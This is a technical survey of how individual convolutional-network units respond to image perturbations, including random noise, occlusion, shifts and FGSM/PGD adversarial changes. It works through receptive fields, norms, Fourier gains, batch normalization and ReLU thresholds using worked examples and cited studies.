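# Unit-level sensitivity of convolutional networks to input perturbations

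## Convolutional units and the kinds of change an image can undergo

A convolutional neural network is a neural network whose layers apply small learned filters at every position of their input. It is most often used to classify images. Researchers used such networks for character recognition in the 1990s. According to Dumoulin and Visin's *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), their present popularity dates from 2012, when one of them beat the best earlier results on ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories.

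A unit is the part of the network that holds one filter. Its sensitivity is how much its values change when the image changes slightly. Networks that classify ordinary photographs well can still misclassify them when someone alters every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Examining units is one way to find where in the network a small change becomes a large one.

### From one filter to a layer

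Suppose the input is a greyscale image of five by five pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The three left-hand columns have brightness 0.2 and the two right-hand columns 0.9, so there is a vertical edge between them. The filter (many papers say "kernel") is three by three, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right.

The layer places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products. The sum is 0 because the left and right columns of the patch are equally bright. One step to the right, the patch includes the fourth column, and the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.1. The next step to the right also gives 2.1. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the output is a 3 × 3 grid in which each row is 0, 2.1, 2.1.

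Two settings, padding and stride, change the size of that grid. Padding adds a border of zeros around the image so that the filter can also sit at the edges. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down. In the example, a border one pixel wide would keep the output at five by five.

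After the sum comes a constant, the bias, and then the activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone:

z = w·x + b

a = ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The input patch under the filter, written as a list, is x, and the list of weights is w. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives w·x. The pre-activation is z, and the activation is a. With a bias of −0.5, each row of pre-activations in the example is −0.5, 1.6, 1.6, and each row of activations is 0, 1.6, 1.6. The whole grid is the unit's feature map, and each entry is the unit's value at one position.

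A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and the filter has a separate three-by-three sheet of weights for each, making 27 weights in all. The layer applies each sheet to its own channel and adds the results position by position, so a unit still produces a single feature map. A layer with 64 units produces 64 feature maps, which are the input channels of the next layer, so each three-by-three filter in that layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The formula for z is the same, with longer lists.

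Many networks insert batch normalization between the filter and the activation function. *Batch Normalization* (2015) sets out the procedure, which subtracts the mean μ of the filter's response, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Each feature map has one γ and one β, shared across all positions. Subtracting the mean would cancel any bias in the filter, so β replaces it. During training, μ and σ are computed from the current batch of images. After training they stay fixed, and the whole step can be folded into the filter, with new weights γw/σ and new bias β − γμ/σ (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). So z = w·x + b still describes a unit in a trained network, where z is the pre-activation after normalization. A researcher who measures sensitivity with the network still in training mode measures something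 slightly different, since changing one image also shifts the mean for the rest of its batch.

Pooling usually comes after the activation function. It slides a window over each feature map and keeps the largest value in the window (max pooling) or the average, which makes the map smaller. A feature that moves by a pixel often stays inside the same window, so pooling makes the network somewhat less sensitive to small shifts.

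### The receptive field

A unit in the first layer depends, at each position, on nine pixels of a greyscale image. A unit in the second layer depends on nine positions of the first, which between them cover five by five pixels. The region of the image that can affect a unit at a given position is its receptive field, and a change outside it leaves the value there exactly as it was. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r for a network without branches:

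r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Starting from one pixel, each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Three layers of three-by-three filters with stride 1 give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Adding a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2 before the last layer gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10, because the last filter's adjacent inputs are now two pixels apart in the image. Araujo and colleagues list much larger fields for well-known image classifiers: 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. They note that in the newer networks the field usually covers the entire image. Deep in such a network, the guarantee that changes outside the field don't affect a unit therefore rules out little.

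Pixels inside the receptive field do not all influence the unit equally. With two layers of three-by-three filters, the central pixel can reach the unit by nine different paths and a corner pixel by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that under simplifying assumptions influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian. The region with appreciable influence, which they call the effective receptive field, then widens with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field widens in proportion to the number of layers. Their proof covers idealized networks, and they also observed the effective field growing during training. Still, covering part of an image with a grey patch may affect the unit a great deal if the patch is at the centre of the field and hardly at all if it is near the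 edge.

Papers define "receptive field" differently. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the term for the region of the previous layer to which a neuron connects. They use "effective receptive field" for the whole area of the image that could influence the neuron, which Luo and colleagues call the "receptive field".

### Two meanings of "neuron"

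Papers use "neuron" even less consistently. In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) and in Le and Borji's paper, a neuron connects to one local patch of the input, so it is a filter at one position. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats a whole channel as the output of a neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017) writes layer[x,y,z] for a neuron at one position and layer[:,:,z] for the entire channel. Below, "unit" means the whole channel, and "unit at a position" means a single entry in it.

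Measured sensitivity depends on whether a neuron is a whole channel or a single position in its feature map. Zhang and colleagues compute sensitivity by taking the absolute change at each position of the feature map, averaging over positions and then averaging over images. If a map has 100 positions and a perturbation changes one of them by 5 and the rest not at all, the channel scores 0.05 for that image. Treating each position as a neuron would instead give one neuron that changed by 5 and 99 that did not change. A second channel in which every position changed by 0.05 would also score 0.05, although no position in it changed much.

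A unit's measured sensitivity also depends on whether the researcher averages its activation map before or after taking the difference. Suppose the example picture slides one pixel to the left, with more of the bright region coming in on the right. The activations in each row go from 0, 1.6, 1.6 to 1.6, 1.6, 0. The map's average and maximum do not change, but the average absolute change, position by position, is about 1.07, as large as the average activation itself. The same unit therefore appears perfectly stable if the researcher averages first and very sensitive if the researcher takes the difference first. Sensitivity figures from two papers are comparable only if both were calculated in the same order.

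### Kinds of change

A changed image can be written as x + δ, where x is the original image and the perturbation δ lists the change in every pixel. In random noise, those changes are drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the network. Random noise is one kind of corruption. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that preserve its content and are not designed to fool a network. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies fifteen types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, at five severities each: several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as altered contrast or JPEG compression.

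Occlusion hides part of the image, typically under a patch of uniform grey. Geometric transformations move the content by shifting, rotating, scaling or tilting it. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, with sequences of such transformations, including one that shifts the photograph sideways by one pixel per frame. These categories overlap. ImageNet-C includes elastic stretching among its digital corruptions, although it moves pixels, and heavy snow hides parts of a scene much as a grey patch would.

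Adversarial perturbations differ from all of these because someone computes them from the network itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case corruption robustness, which is the classifier's expected accuracy over a range of corruptions, from worst-case adversarial robustness, which is its accuracy under the most damaging δ within a size limit. A unit's sensitivity can likewise be measured by how far its value moves on average under noise, or by how far it could move under the worst perturbation of a given size. A unit that hardly responds to noise may still change a lot under the worst perturbation.

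### Measuring the size of a change

The size limit, written ε, needs a definition of size, and three are in common use. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any pixel. Suppose an image has three pixels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and δ = (2, −3, 6). Then:

‖δ‖₁ = 2 + 3 + 6 = 11

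‖δ‖₂ = √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7

‖δ‖∞ = 6

The perturbation (6, 6, 6) has the same L∞ norm, but its L1 norm is 18 and its L2 norm is about 10.4. An L∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full amount at once, so the total change can be large in an image with many pixels. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an L∞ limit of 2 allows an L2 norm of up to 2 × √3,072, or about 111. Zhang and colleagues use an L∞ limit of 2 and an L2 limit of 80 in the same set of analyses (presumably both on the 0-to-255 scale), and these limits are much closer in size than they look.

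None of these norms suits geometric changes. Shifting the example picture by one pixel changed a column from 0.2 to 0.9, an L∞ change of 0.7 out of a full range of 1, though a viewer would barely notice the shift. Pixels of shift or degrees of rotation are better measures.

### Computing an adversarial perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network.

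Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the image back within the size limit whenever it exceeds it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD as their main tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starting it from many random points within the limit.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 such starts per image, on five images each from CIFAR-10 and the digit set MNIST, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case that gradient-following methods can find. As they concede, it cannot rule out isolated worse points, so a PGD result is a lower bound on the true worst case.

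Goodfellow and colleagues also compared FGSM with random noise. Their ordinary MNIST network, which was not convolutional, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on images with random changes of ±ε in each pixel left the error at 86.2%, while training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%. Their explanation is that zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum. A convolutional filter also computes a weighted sum, so noise of matching size is a good control for separating the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size.

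Both methods also work when the classifier's loss L is replaced with the value of one unit at one position, or with the average of its feature map. The same steps then find a perturbation that raises that unit. They use the input-unit gradient, which is the derivative of the unit's value with respect to the pixels. Luo and colleagues compute it by placing a 1 at the chosen position and 0 everywhere else in the layer, then backpropagating to the image. The pre-activation is a safer target than the ReLU output, because when the output is zero its gradient is also zero and gives no direction for changing the image.

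FGSM is exact for a first-layer unit at one position, since the gradient is just the filter. The edge unit in the example rises as far as ε allows when the left column of the patch is darkened by ε, the right column is brightened by ε and the middle is left alone. Deeper in the network, the gradient changes as the image does, so PGD's repeated steps start to help. *Feature Visualization* describes a related procedure that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to excite a chosen unit, with no limit on the size of the change. Without further constraints, this produces an image full of high-frequency patterns, which the article links to adversarial examples.

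### Moving the unit and moving the output

How much a unit responds to a change in the image is separate from how much the network's output responds to a change in the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) distinguishes the two by splitting the network at the unit's layer. One function maps the image to the unit's activation, and a second maps that activation, together with the activations of all the other units in the layer, to the output. A unit's activation may therefore change greatly under a perturbation with little effect on the output, because the next layer gives it weights close to zero. A small change in activation can also alter the network's decision if the next layer gives the unit a large weight.

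This section concerns the path from the image to the unit, which experiments do not always separate from the effects of later layers. Zhang and colleagues compute their perturbations against the classifier's output and then record how much each unit changes. These perturbations favour directions that affect the output, so the measurements partly reflect how later layers use each unit. Perturbations aimed at the unit itself avoid this problem but require a separate computation for every unit.

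## How a change in the image reaches a unit before activation

At one position, a first-layer unit computes z = w·x + b. When the patch under the filter changes from x to x + δ, the new value is w·(x + δ) + b, or w·x + w·δ + b. Subtracting the old value leaves

Δz = w·δ

The original patch and the bias both cancel, so a given δ changes the pre-activation by the same amount whether the photograph shows a dog or a blank wall. A pixel that is already white can't get any brighter, so δ has to be the change that remains after clipping.

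### The worst case and the noise case

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Pixel i contributes wᵢδᵢ to the sum, and this product is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Adding up the contributions gives

largest Δz = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Flipping every sign in δ lowers the unit's weighted sum by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues write the maximum change as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, and they base their explanation of adversarial examples on it. Since ε doesn't depend on n, the change in the weighted sum can grow in proportion to n, so many input changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum.

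Random noise mostly cancels. If the changes are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of w·δ is zero too. The variances of the separate terms add up to σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), so

standard deviation of Δz = σ‖w‖₂

The noise must be independent from pixel to pixel, but it does not have to be Gaussian. Fog and blur change neighbouring pixels together, so the formula can be badly wrong for them.

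For example, the edge filter [1, 0, −1; 2, 0, −2; 1, 0, −1]/8, with rows separated by semicolons, gives a positive value where the left side of the patch is brighter than the right. Here ε and σ are both 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

- The absolute weights add up to 8/8 = 1, so the worst case is 0.031.
- The squared weights add up to 12/64, whose square root is 0.433, so the noise standard deviation is about 0.014.
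- The weights themselves add up to 0, so brightening every pixel equally has no effect.

The worst δ brightens the left column by eight grey levels and darkens the right column by eight, which makes it a faint vertical edge. A strong edge, with brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, gives this unit a value of 0.35. The worst δ changes the unit's value by 9% of that, and typical noise changes it by 4%.

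The two cases are fairly close here. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 sometimes changes a pixel by more than eight grey levels, and at about one position in fifty it changes the unit's pre-activation value by more than the "worst case" of 0.031.

The gap between the worst case and noise widens with the number of inputs. With ε = σ, the ratio of the two is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and reaches its maximum, √n, if all n weights have the same size. That maximum is 3 for a three-by-three greyscale filter, about 5 for a three-by-three colour filter and about 12 for a seven-by-seven colour filter. For a three-by-three filter over 256 channels, which has 2,304 inputs, it is 48. Weights that follow a bell curve give a ratio of roughly 0.8 of the maximum, so a filter does not have to be unusual to have a large gap.

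The figure of 48 applies to changes in the filter's direct inputs, which are activations from the previous layer. An attacker who controls only the image may not be able to produce the required pattern in all 2,304 of them.

The comparison is simpler with an L2 limit. A perturbation of length r can change the pre-activation by at most r‖w‖₂, which the attacker achieves by making δ proportional to w. Noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√n. A perturbation of that length along w changes the pre-activation by σ√n‖w‖₂, which is √n times the standard deviation of the change caused by the noise, whatever the weights are.

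### From one position to the whole feature map

The formulas so far concern a unit at one position. Neighbouring patches overlap, so their worst perturbations can conflict. Darkening a column raises the edge unit at the position where that column is on the right of the patch, and lowers it two steps further along, where the column is on the left. If the image wrapped around at its edges, both horizontally and vertically, the average change over the map would be the sum of the weights times the average of δ. For this filter that is zero, so no perturbation could raise the unit at every position at once. In an ordinary image, a perturbation can raise it at every position away from the borders, but only slightly. For example, if δ falls steadily from +ε at the left edge to −ε at the right, it is slightly larger in the left column of each patch than in the right column. In an image 32 pixels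 wide, this raises the unit at each of those positions by about 0.002, compared with a worst case of 0.031 for a single position.

A striped perturbation can still change the unit's value by the full 0.031 at every position. It brightens two columns of pixels by ε, darkens the next two by ε, and repeats this pattern across the image. The left and right columns of any patch are two pixels apart, so their changes always have opposite signs. The unit's value rises by ε at half the positions and falls by ε at the other half.

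Stripes are a simple case of a general way to describe perturbations. The Fourier transform writes any image or perturbation as a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency, which is the number of cycles per pixel in each direction. When a filter slides over a wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency with a different height and a sideways shift. The ratio of the heights is the filter's gain at that frequency. For the edge filter, a wave with f cycles per pixel across and g cycles per pixel down has a gain of

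|sin(2πf)| · cos²(πg)

| Pattern added to the image | Gain |
|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 0 |
| Vertical stripes repeating every 16 pixels | 0.38 |
| Vertical stripes repeating every 8 pixels | 0.71 |
| Vertical stripes repeating every 4 pixels | 1 |
| Vertical stripes repeating every 2 pixels | 0 |
| Horizontal stripes of any width | 0 |

The filter passes vertical stripes of medium width and blocks very broad and very fine ones. The finest stripes have no effect because the left and right columns of every patch are equally bright.

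*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) proves that, for a filter with one input channel, the gain at each frequency is the magnitude of the filter's two-dimensional Fourier transform at that frequency. The filter can multiply a perturbation's L2 norm by at most the largest of these gains.

Independent noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so its effect depends on the filter's root-mean-square gain. For the edge filter, this gain is 0.433, which equals the ‖w‖₂ in the noise formula. A perturbation concentrated in the four-pixel stripes has a gain of 1.

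The proof assumes wrap-around padding, in which a filter that runs off the right edge of the image picks up pixels from the left edge. Most networks pad with zeros, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the exact decomposition into waves then fails. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats wrap-around convolution as an approximation to ordinary convolution. The approximation is reasonable for one three-by-three layer, because the two differ only at border positions, which make up 12% of a 32 × 32 image and under 2% of a 224 × 224 one. The border effects spread further inward with each additional layer.

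### Stacked convolutions

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the analysis to filters with several input channels and to several layers. Each sheet of weights changes a wave's height and position but not its frequency, and adding waves of the same frequency gives another wave of that frequency. A wave therefore keeps its frequency through a stack of convolutional layers, in every unit. To find the perturbation that the stack magnifies most, it is enough to find the combination of red, green and blue that it magnifies most at each frequency, then compare the results.

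They prove that the most sensitive directions of such a stack are Fourier basis functions, which are single waves whose strength and shift can differ between colour channels. These waves are complex-valued, but images are real-valued, so in practice each wave appears together with its mirror frequency as ordinary stripes. The proof assumes wrap-around padding, a stride of 1 and no activation function between the layers. Sensitivity is measured by the L2 norm of the whole output. Because a stack may end in a single channel, the result covers one unit's entire feature map. It doesn't cover a unit at one position, for which the most effective perturbation is confined to the receptive field.

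Tsuzuku and Sato relax some of the assumptions. The result still holds with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A stride above 1 weakens it. With a stride of 2 on an input 32 pixels wide, waves of 3 and 19 cycles have the same values at the positions the filter visits, so the most sensitive direction may combine up to four frequencies (two across, two down). Average pooling has the same effect. The proof doesn't cover ReLU or max pooling, because they turn one frequency into several.

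To test how far this holds in real networks, they added a single wave to test images and counted how often the predicted class changed. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10/255, the best wave changed between 51% and 82% of predictions, depending on the architecture. Random noise within the same limit changed 5% to 8%. The comparison favours the wave somewhat, because they chose its frequency based on how well it worked against that network. Still, a fully connected network mostly lacked such weaknesses, as expected if convolution causes them. On MNIST, both perturbations had little effect on three of the four convolutional networks. All these figures count changed predictions, which also depend on every later layer, so they test the theory only indirectly.

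In another experiment, on the filters alone, Tsuzuku and Sato trained layers of three-by-three filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen frequency in a 32 × 32 input, then tested them on all the other frequencies. The layers also responded strongly to neighbouring frequencies. A filter three pixels wide can't distinguish waves of nearly the same length, so a first-layer unit sensitive to one pattern of stripes is also sensitive to a band of similar ones.

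### Which frequencies trained first layers pass

The theory does not determine which band that will be, since it depends on the weights. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured it in trained networks. They cut patches from the training images and computed the principal components, which are patterns ordered from those that vary most between patches to those that vary least. In natural images the first components are smooth and the later ones increasingly fine, so each corresponds roughly to a band of frequencies. For each component u, they averaged (w·u)² over all the filters in the layer. Since Δz = w·δ, the square root of that average is the typical change in the layer's pre-activations from adding u to a patch.

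The trained layers were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and much less sensitive to very low and very high ones. Before training, with random weights, sensitivity was nearly equal across frequencies. Sensitivity profiles from different random starts of VGG11 had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and the profiles of VGG11 and ResNet18 had correlations of 0.80 to 0.92.

Chowers and Weiss give two good reasons to doubt that the networks emphasize intermediate frequencies because these are useful for recognizing objects. Deep networks performed almost as well with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. Networks trained on random labels, where there is nothing to recognize, also developed nearly the same profile as normally trained ones (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96).

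Their own explanation starts from a linear network with one hidden layer. For it they derive that the sensitivity to a component, up to a constant and a remainder from the starting weights, is

e = |1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ| / λ

where λ² is the average squared strength of that component in the training patches, η is the learning rate and t is the number of training steps. For small t this is close to ηtλ, so smooth patterns, which are strong in natural images, come first. As t grows without limit it approaches 1/λ, and the fine patterns dominate. A network that stops training somewhere in between has its peak in between.

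The derivation assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, which is false for photographs. In the paper's measurements, the correlation between pixels ten apart is above 0.5. Yet Chowers and Weiss report that the formula fits the profiles of ordinary VGG and ResNet networks very well, so the assumption may matter less than it seems to.

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simple convolutional network trained without labels. The network learns by contrastive learning, which trains it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. The paper defines sensitivity to a frequency as the total size of the network's output for a pure wave of that frequency, and computes it directly from the weights. The first-layer filters converged to waves. The sensitive frequencies formed a ring around zero frequency for artificial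 fractal images and a diamond for CIFAR-10.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) instead measured responses by perturbing images. They added one wave of fixed L2 norm to an image, ran the original and perturbed versions through a Wide ResNet, and recorded the L2 norm of the difference in the initial convolutional layer's output. They also measured the difference after three later blocks of layers and at the class scores. Repeating this for every frequency gives a heat map of each layer's sensitivity.

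Yin and colleagues made these maps for networks trained in five ways: normally, with Gaussian noise, adversarially (which also tends to make filters smoother), with noise that had the spectrum of fog, and with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. Their method is good, but for the first layer they published only coloured maps, without discussion or numbers to compare with other work. If the first layer's output is recorded before any activation function, Δz = w·δ implies that its map is the same for every image, apart from clipping.

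Yin and colleagues' numbers and descriptions concern the classifier's errors. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies, including the high frequencies that the first layers measured by Chowers and Weiss pass only weakly. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the networks differ and the waves were fairly strong. But they suggest that a weak first-layer response to a frequency does little to protect the output, because later layers can magnify what remains.

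A classifier can be robust even if its first layer responds to fine detail. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images with noise in one randomly placed square. They report that these networks made better use of high frequencies in their lower layers without being too sensitive to them in later ones. A Wide ResNet trained this way classified 96.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 96.2% for the baseline, and its average error on corrupted images was about 20% lower.

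### What batch normalization does to the change

After training, batch normalization multiplies the filter's response by a fixed number and adds another. Write s for the standard deviation it divides by, to keep it apart from the noise σ, and γ for the learned scale. The added constant cancels just as the bias did, and

Δz = (γ/s) · w·δ

Both the worst case and the noise standard deviation scale by |γ|/s, so their ratio stays the same. If the edge filter's responses to training images have a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ is 1, the worst case rises from 0.031 to 0.31. In a unit whose responses have half that standard deviation, the same w·δ would produce twice the change.

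With γ = 1, the normalized change is w·δ divided by s, the response's usual spread. The size of the raw weights then doesn't indicate sensitivity. Multiplying them all by ten also multiplies s by ten (ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator), so the change in z stays the same. Comparing units by ‖w‖₁ or ‖w‖₂ therefore requires folding the normalization into the weights first.

Tsuzuku and Sato use the same folding to show that their result still holds with normalization, because normalization multiplies every position in a channel by the same factor. The factors differ between channels, however, so normalization in an early layer can change which wave affects a later unit most.

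Preprocessing can also rescale the change. Researchers commonly divide each colour channel by its standard deviation before the first layer, as Tsuzuku and Sato do for CIFAR. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the image becomes about 0.125 when it reaches the filter.

### First-order estimates for deeper units

Beyond the first layer, activation functions lie between the image and the unit, and Δz = w·δ no longer holds exactly. The usual replacement is a first-order estimate. Let g be the input-unit gradient of the pre-activation at one position, computed at the image x. Then for a small enough δ

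Δz ≈ g·δ

The gradient g replaces the filter w in all the earlier formulas. The estimated worst-case change is ε‖g‖₁, and the estimated noise standard deviation is σ‖g‖₂. Unlike w, g depends on the image, so a deeper unit can be sensitive to changes in one photograph and insensitive to changes in another.

Because g covers the whole receptive field, the ratio of the worst-case change to the change from noise can be much larger than in the first layer. VGG-16's receptive field of 212 × 212 pixels has n ≈ 135,000 colour values, so the ratio can be at most √n ≈ 367. The actual ratio will be lower because pixels near the edge of the field have little influence and g is far from even.

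Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of estimate in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*. They derived that independent pixel noise gives a network output a variance of about σ²‖g‖₂², where g is now the gradient of that output. The same reasoning applies to small shifts of the image, where δ is roughly the distance moved times the local slope in brightness, which matches the intuition that images with many sharp edges are sensitive to movement.

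Rodner and colleagues compared the predicted spread with the spread over ten perturbed copies of each image, using photographs of birds and the network AlexNet. The two agreed closely for small perturbations, but the correlation fell when the noise reached a standard deviation of only 4 grey levels, half that used in the edge-filter example. They attribute the drop to both the linear approximation and the small number of copies, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes. They also measured a final output, but the derivation applies equally to a unit because it uses nothing specific to outputs.

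The estimate fails because g changes as the image changes. In a network built from convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, the space of images divides into regions within which each ReLU stays on or stays off and each pooling window selects the same input. The estimate is exact within a region. Suppose an earlier unit has a pre-activation of −0.01 and the perturbation raises it by 0.031. The unit switches on and passes 0.021 to the next layer, but the estimate omits this contribution because the gradient is computed at the original image, where the unit is off. The opposite error occurs when a unit switches off partway through the change. So ε‖g‖₁ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much a perturbation of size ε can change a deep unit's pre-activation.

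*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the boundaries between linear regions along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different regions, and the line crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. That conclusion is too strong if the explanation requires only rough linearity, because a line can cross many boundaries while the network's function bends very little at each. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one FGSM step, with ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87%. The gradient at the starting image evidently still pointed in a harmful direction, but this doesn't show that g·δ gets the size of the change right.

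The error in the estimate g·δ can easily be measured for any particular perturbation by running the perturbed image through the network and comparing the actual Δz with g·δ. The finding about boundaries is a reason to test adversarial perturbations as well as noise, since an estimate that is accurate in random directions may be much less accurate in the direction an attacker would choose.

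## What the activation function passes on, and the thresholds training sets

When a perturbation changes a unit's pre-activation, the activation function determines how much of the change reaches the next layer. With ReLU, this depends on whether the pre-activation is above or below zero before and after the change.

### Four cases for a ReLU unit

With a bias of −0.05, the earlier edge filter [1, 0, −1; 2, 0, −2; 1, 0, −1]/8 gives a pre-activation of 0.30 for the strong edge, whose weighted sum was 0.35. Fainter edges, with brightness differences of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, give 0.01, −0.02 and −0.04. Under the same limit of 8/255 per pixel, a perturbation can move the pre-activation at any one position by up to 0.031 in either direction.

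| Pre-activation | Range under perturbation | Activation | Range under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.269 to 0.331 | 0.30 | 0.269 to 0.331 |
| 0.01 | −0.021 to 0.041 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.041 |
| −0.02 | −0.051 to 0.011 | 0 | 0 to 0.011 |
| −0.04 | −0.071 to −0.009 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU passes on the whole change at 0.30, where the unit stays active throughout the perturbation, but passes zero to the next layer at −0.04, where the unit stays inactive.

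A unit whose pre-activation is −0.02 switches on if that value rises by more than 0.02. The first 0.02 only brings the pre-activation up to zero, so the next layer receives 0.011 of a 0.031 rise. If the pre-activation starts at 0.01, a fall of 0.01 or more switches the unit off. The activation drops by only 0.01 however large the fall, because it can't go below zero, but a rise passes on in full.

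Random noise also switches units, but less often. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 gives the pre-activation a standard deviation of about 0.014. This noise switches the unit off at about 23% of positions where the pre-activation starts at 0.01, and on at about 7% of positions where it starts at −0.02. Where the pre-activation starts at −0.04, the noise switches the unit on at about one in 600 positions, which is possible only because Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

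### Why ReLU never enlarges a change

At a single position, the change after ReLU is never larger than the change before it:

|ReLU(z + Δz) − ReLU(z)| ≤ |Δz|

The proof checks the four cases.

- **Active throughout.** The activation goes from z to z + Δz, so it changes by exactly Δz.
- **Inactive throughout.** The activation is 0 before and after, so it does not change.
- **Switched on.** Here z ≤ 0 and z + Δz > 0. The activation rises from 0 to z + Δz, which is at most Δz because z is not positive.
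- **Switched off.** Here z > 0 and z + Δz ≤ 0. The activation falls by z, and z is at most −Δz, which equals |Δz| because Δz is negative.

Since this holds at every position, the total absolute change over a feature map can't grow either, nor can the change's L2 norm or largest entry.

ReLU can increase the relative change, however. Suppose a map has two positions, with pre-activations of 0.01 and −0.30, and both rise by 0.031. Before ReLU, the total change is 0.062, or 20% of the map's total absolute value of 0.31. After ReLU, the second position stays at zero, so the total change is 0.031. The map's original total is now only 0.01, which makes the relative change 310%. Measurements are needed to determine whether real feature maps behave this way.

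Zero-mean noise doesn't change the average of a weighted sum, but it does change the average after ReLU. Where the pre-activation is exactly zero, noise raises the activation half the time and never lowers it. The average activation therefore rises by about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation, or 0.005 in the example. Because these changes are all positive, their effects cancel in the next layer only to the extent that its positive and negative weights cancel.

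### Where the threshold comes from

The edge unit gives a positive output only where its weighted sum exceeds 0.05, the negative of its bias. This value is the unit's learned threshold. It differs from a firing threshold, which is the level a researcher chooses above which a unit counts as active.

With batch normalization, the mean μ, the standard deviation s, the learned scale γ and the learned shift β set the threshold together. The pre-activation is

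z = γ(w·x − μ)/s + β

and, if γ is positive, z is above zero when

w·x > μ − βs/γ

If μ = 0, s = 0.1, γ = 1 and β = −0.5, the threshold is 0.05 again. If β = 0, the threshold is the mean response, and a unit whose responses follow a bell curve is active at half of all positions. If β = −1 and γ = 1, the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and the same unit is active at about 16% of positions. A negative γ reverses the inequality, so the unit is active where the response is below the threshold.

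Training usually starts with b = 0, or with γ = 1 and β = 0. Gradient descent then adjusts these values and the weights after every batch to lower the classification loss. The values of μ and s follow from the filter and the training images. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional units, each with its own threshold, and the usual loss includes no target for how often a unit should be active. Researchers influence the thresholds only indirectly, through the data, the starting values and any penalties they add to the loss.

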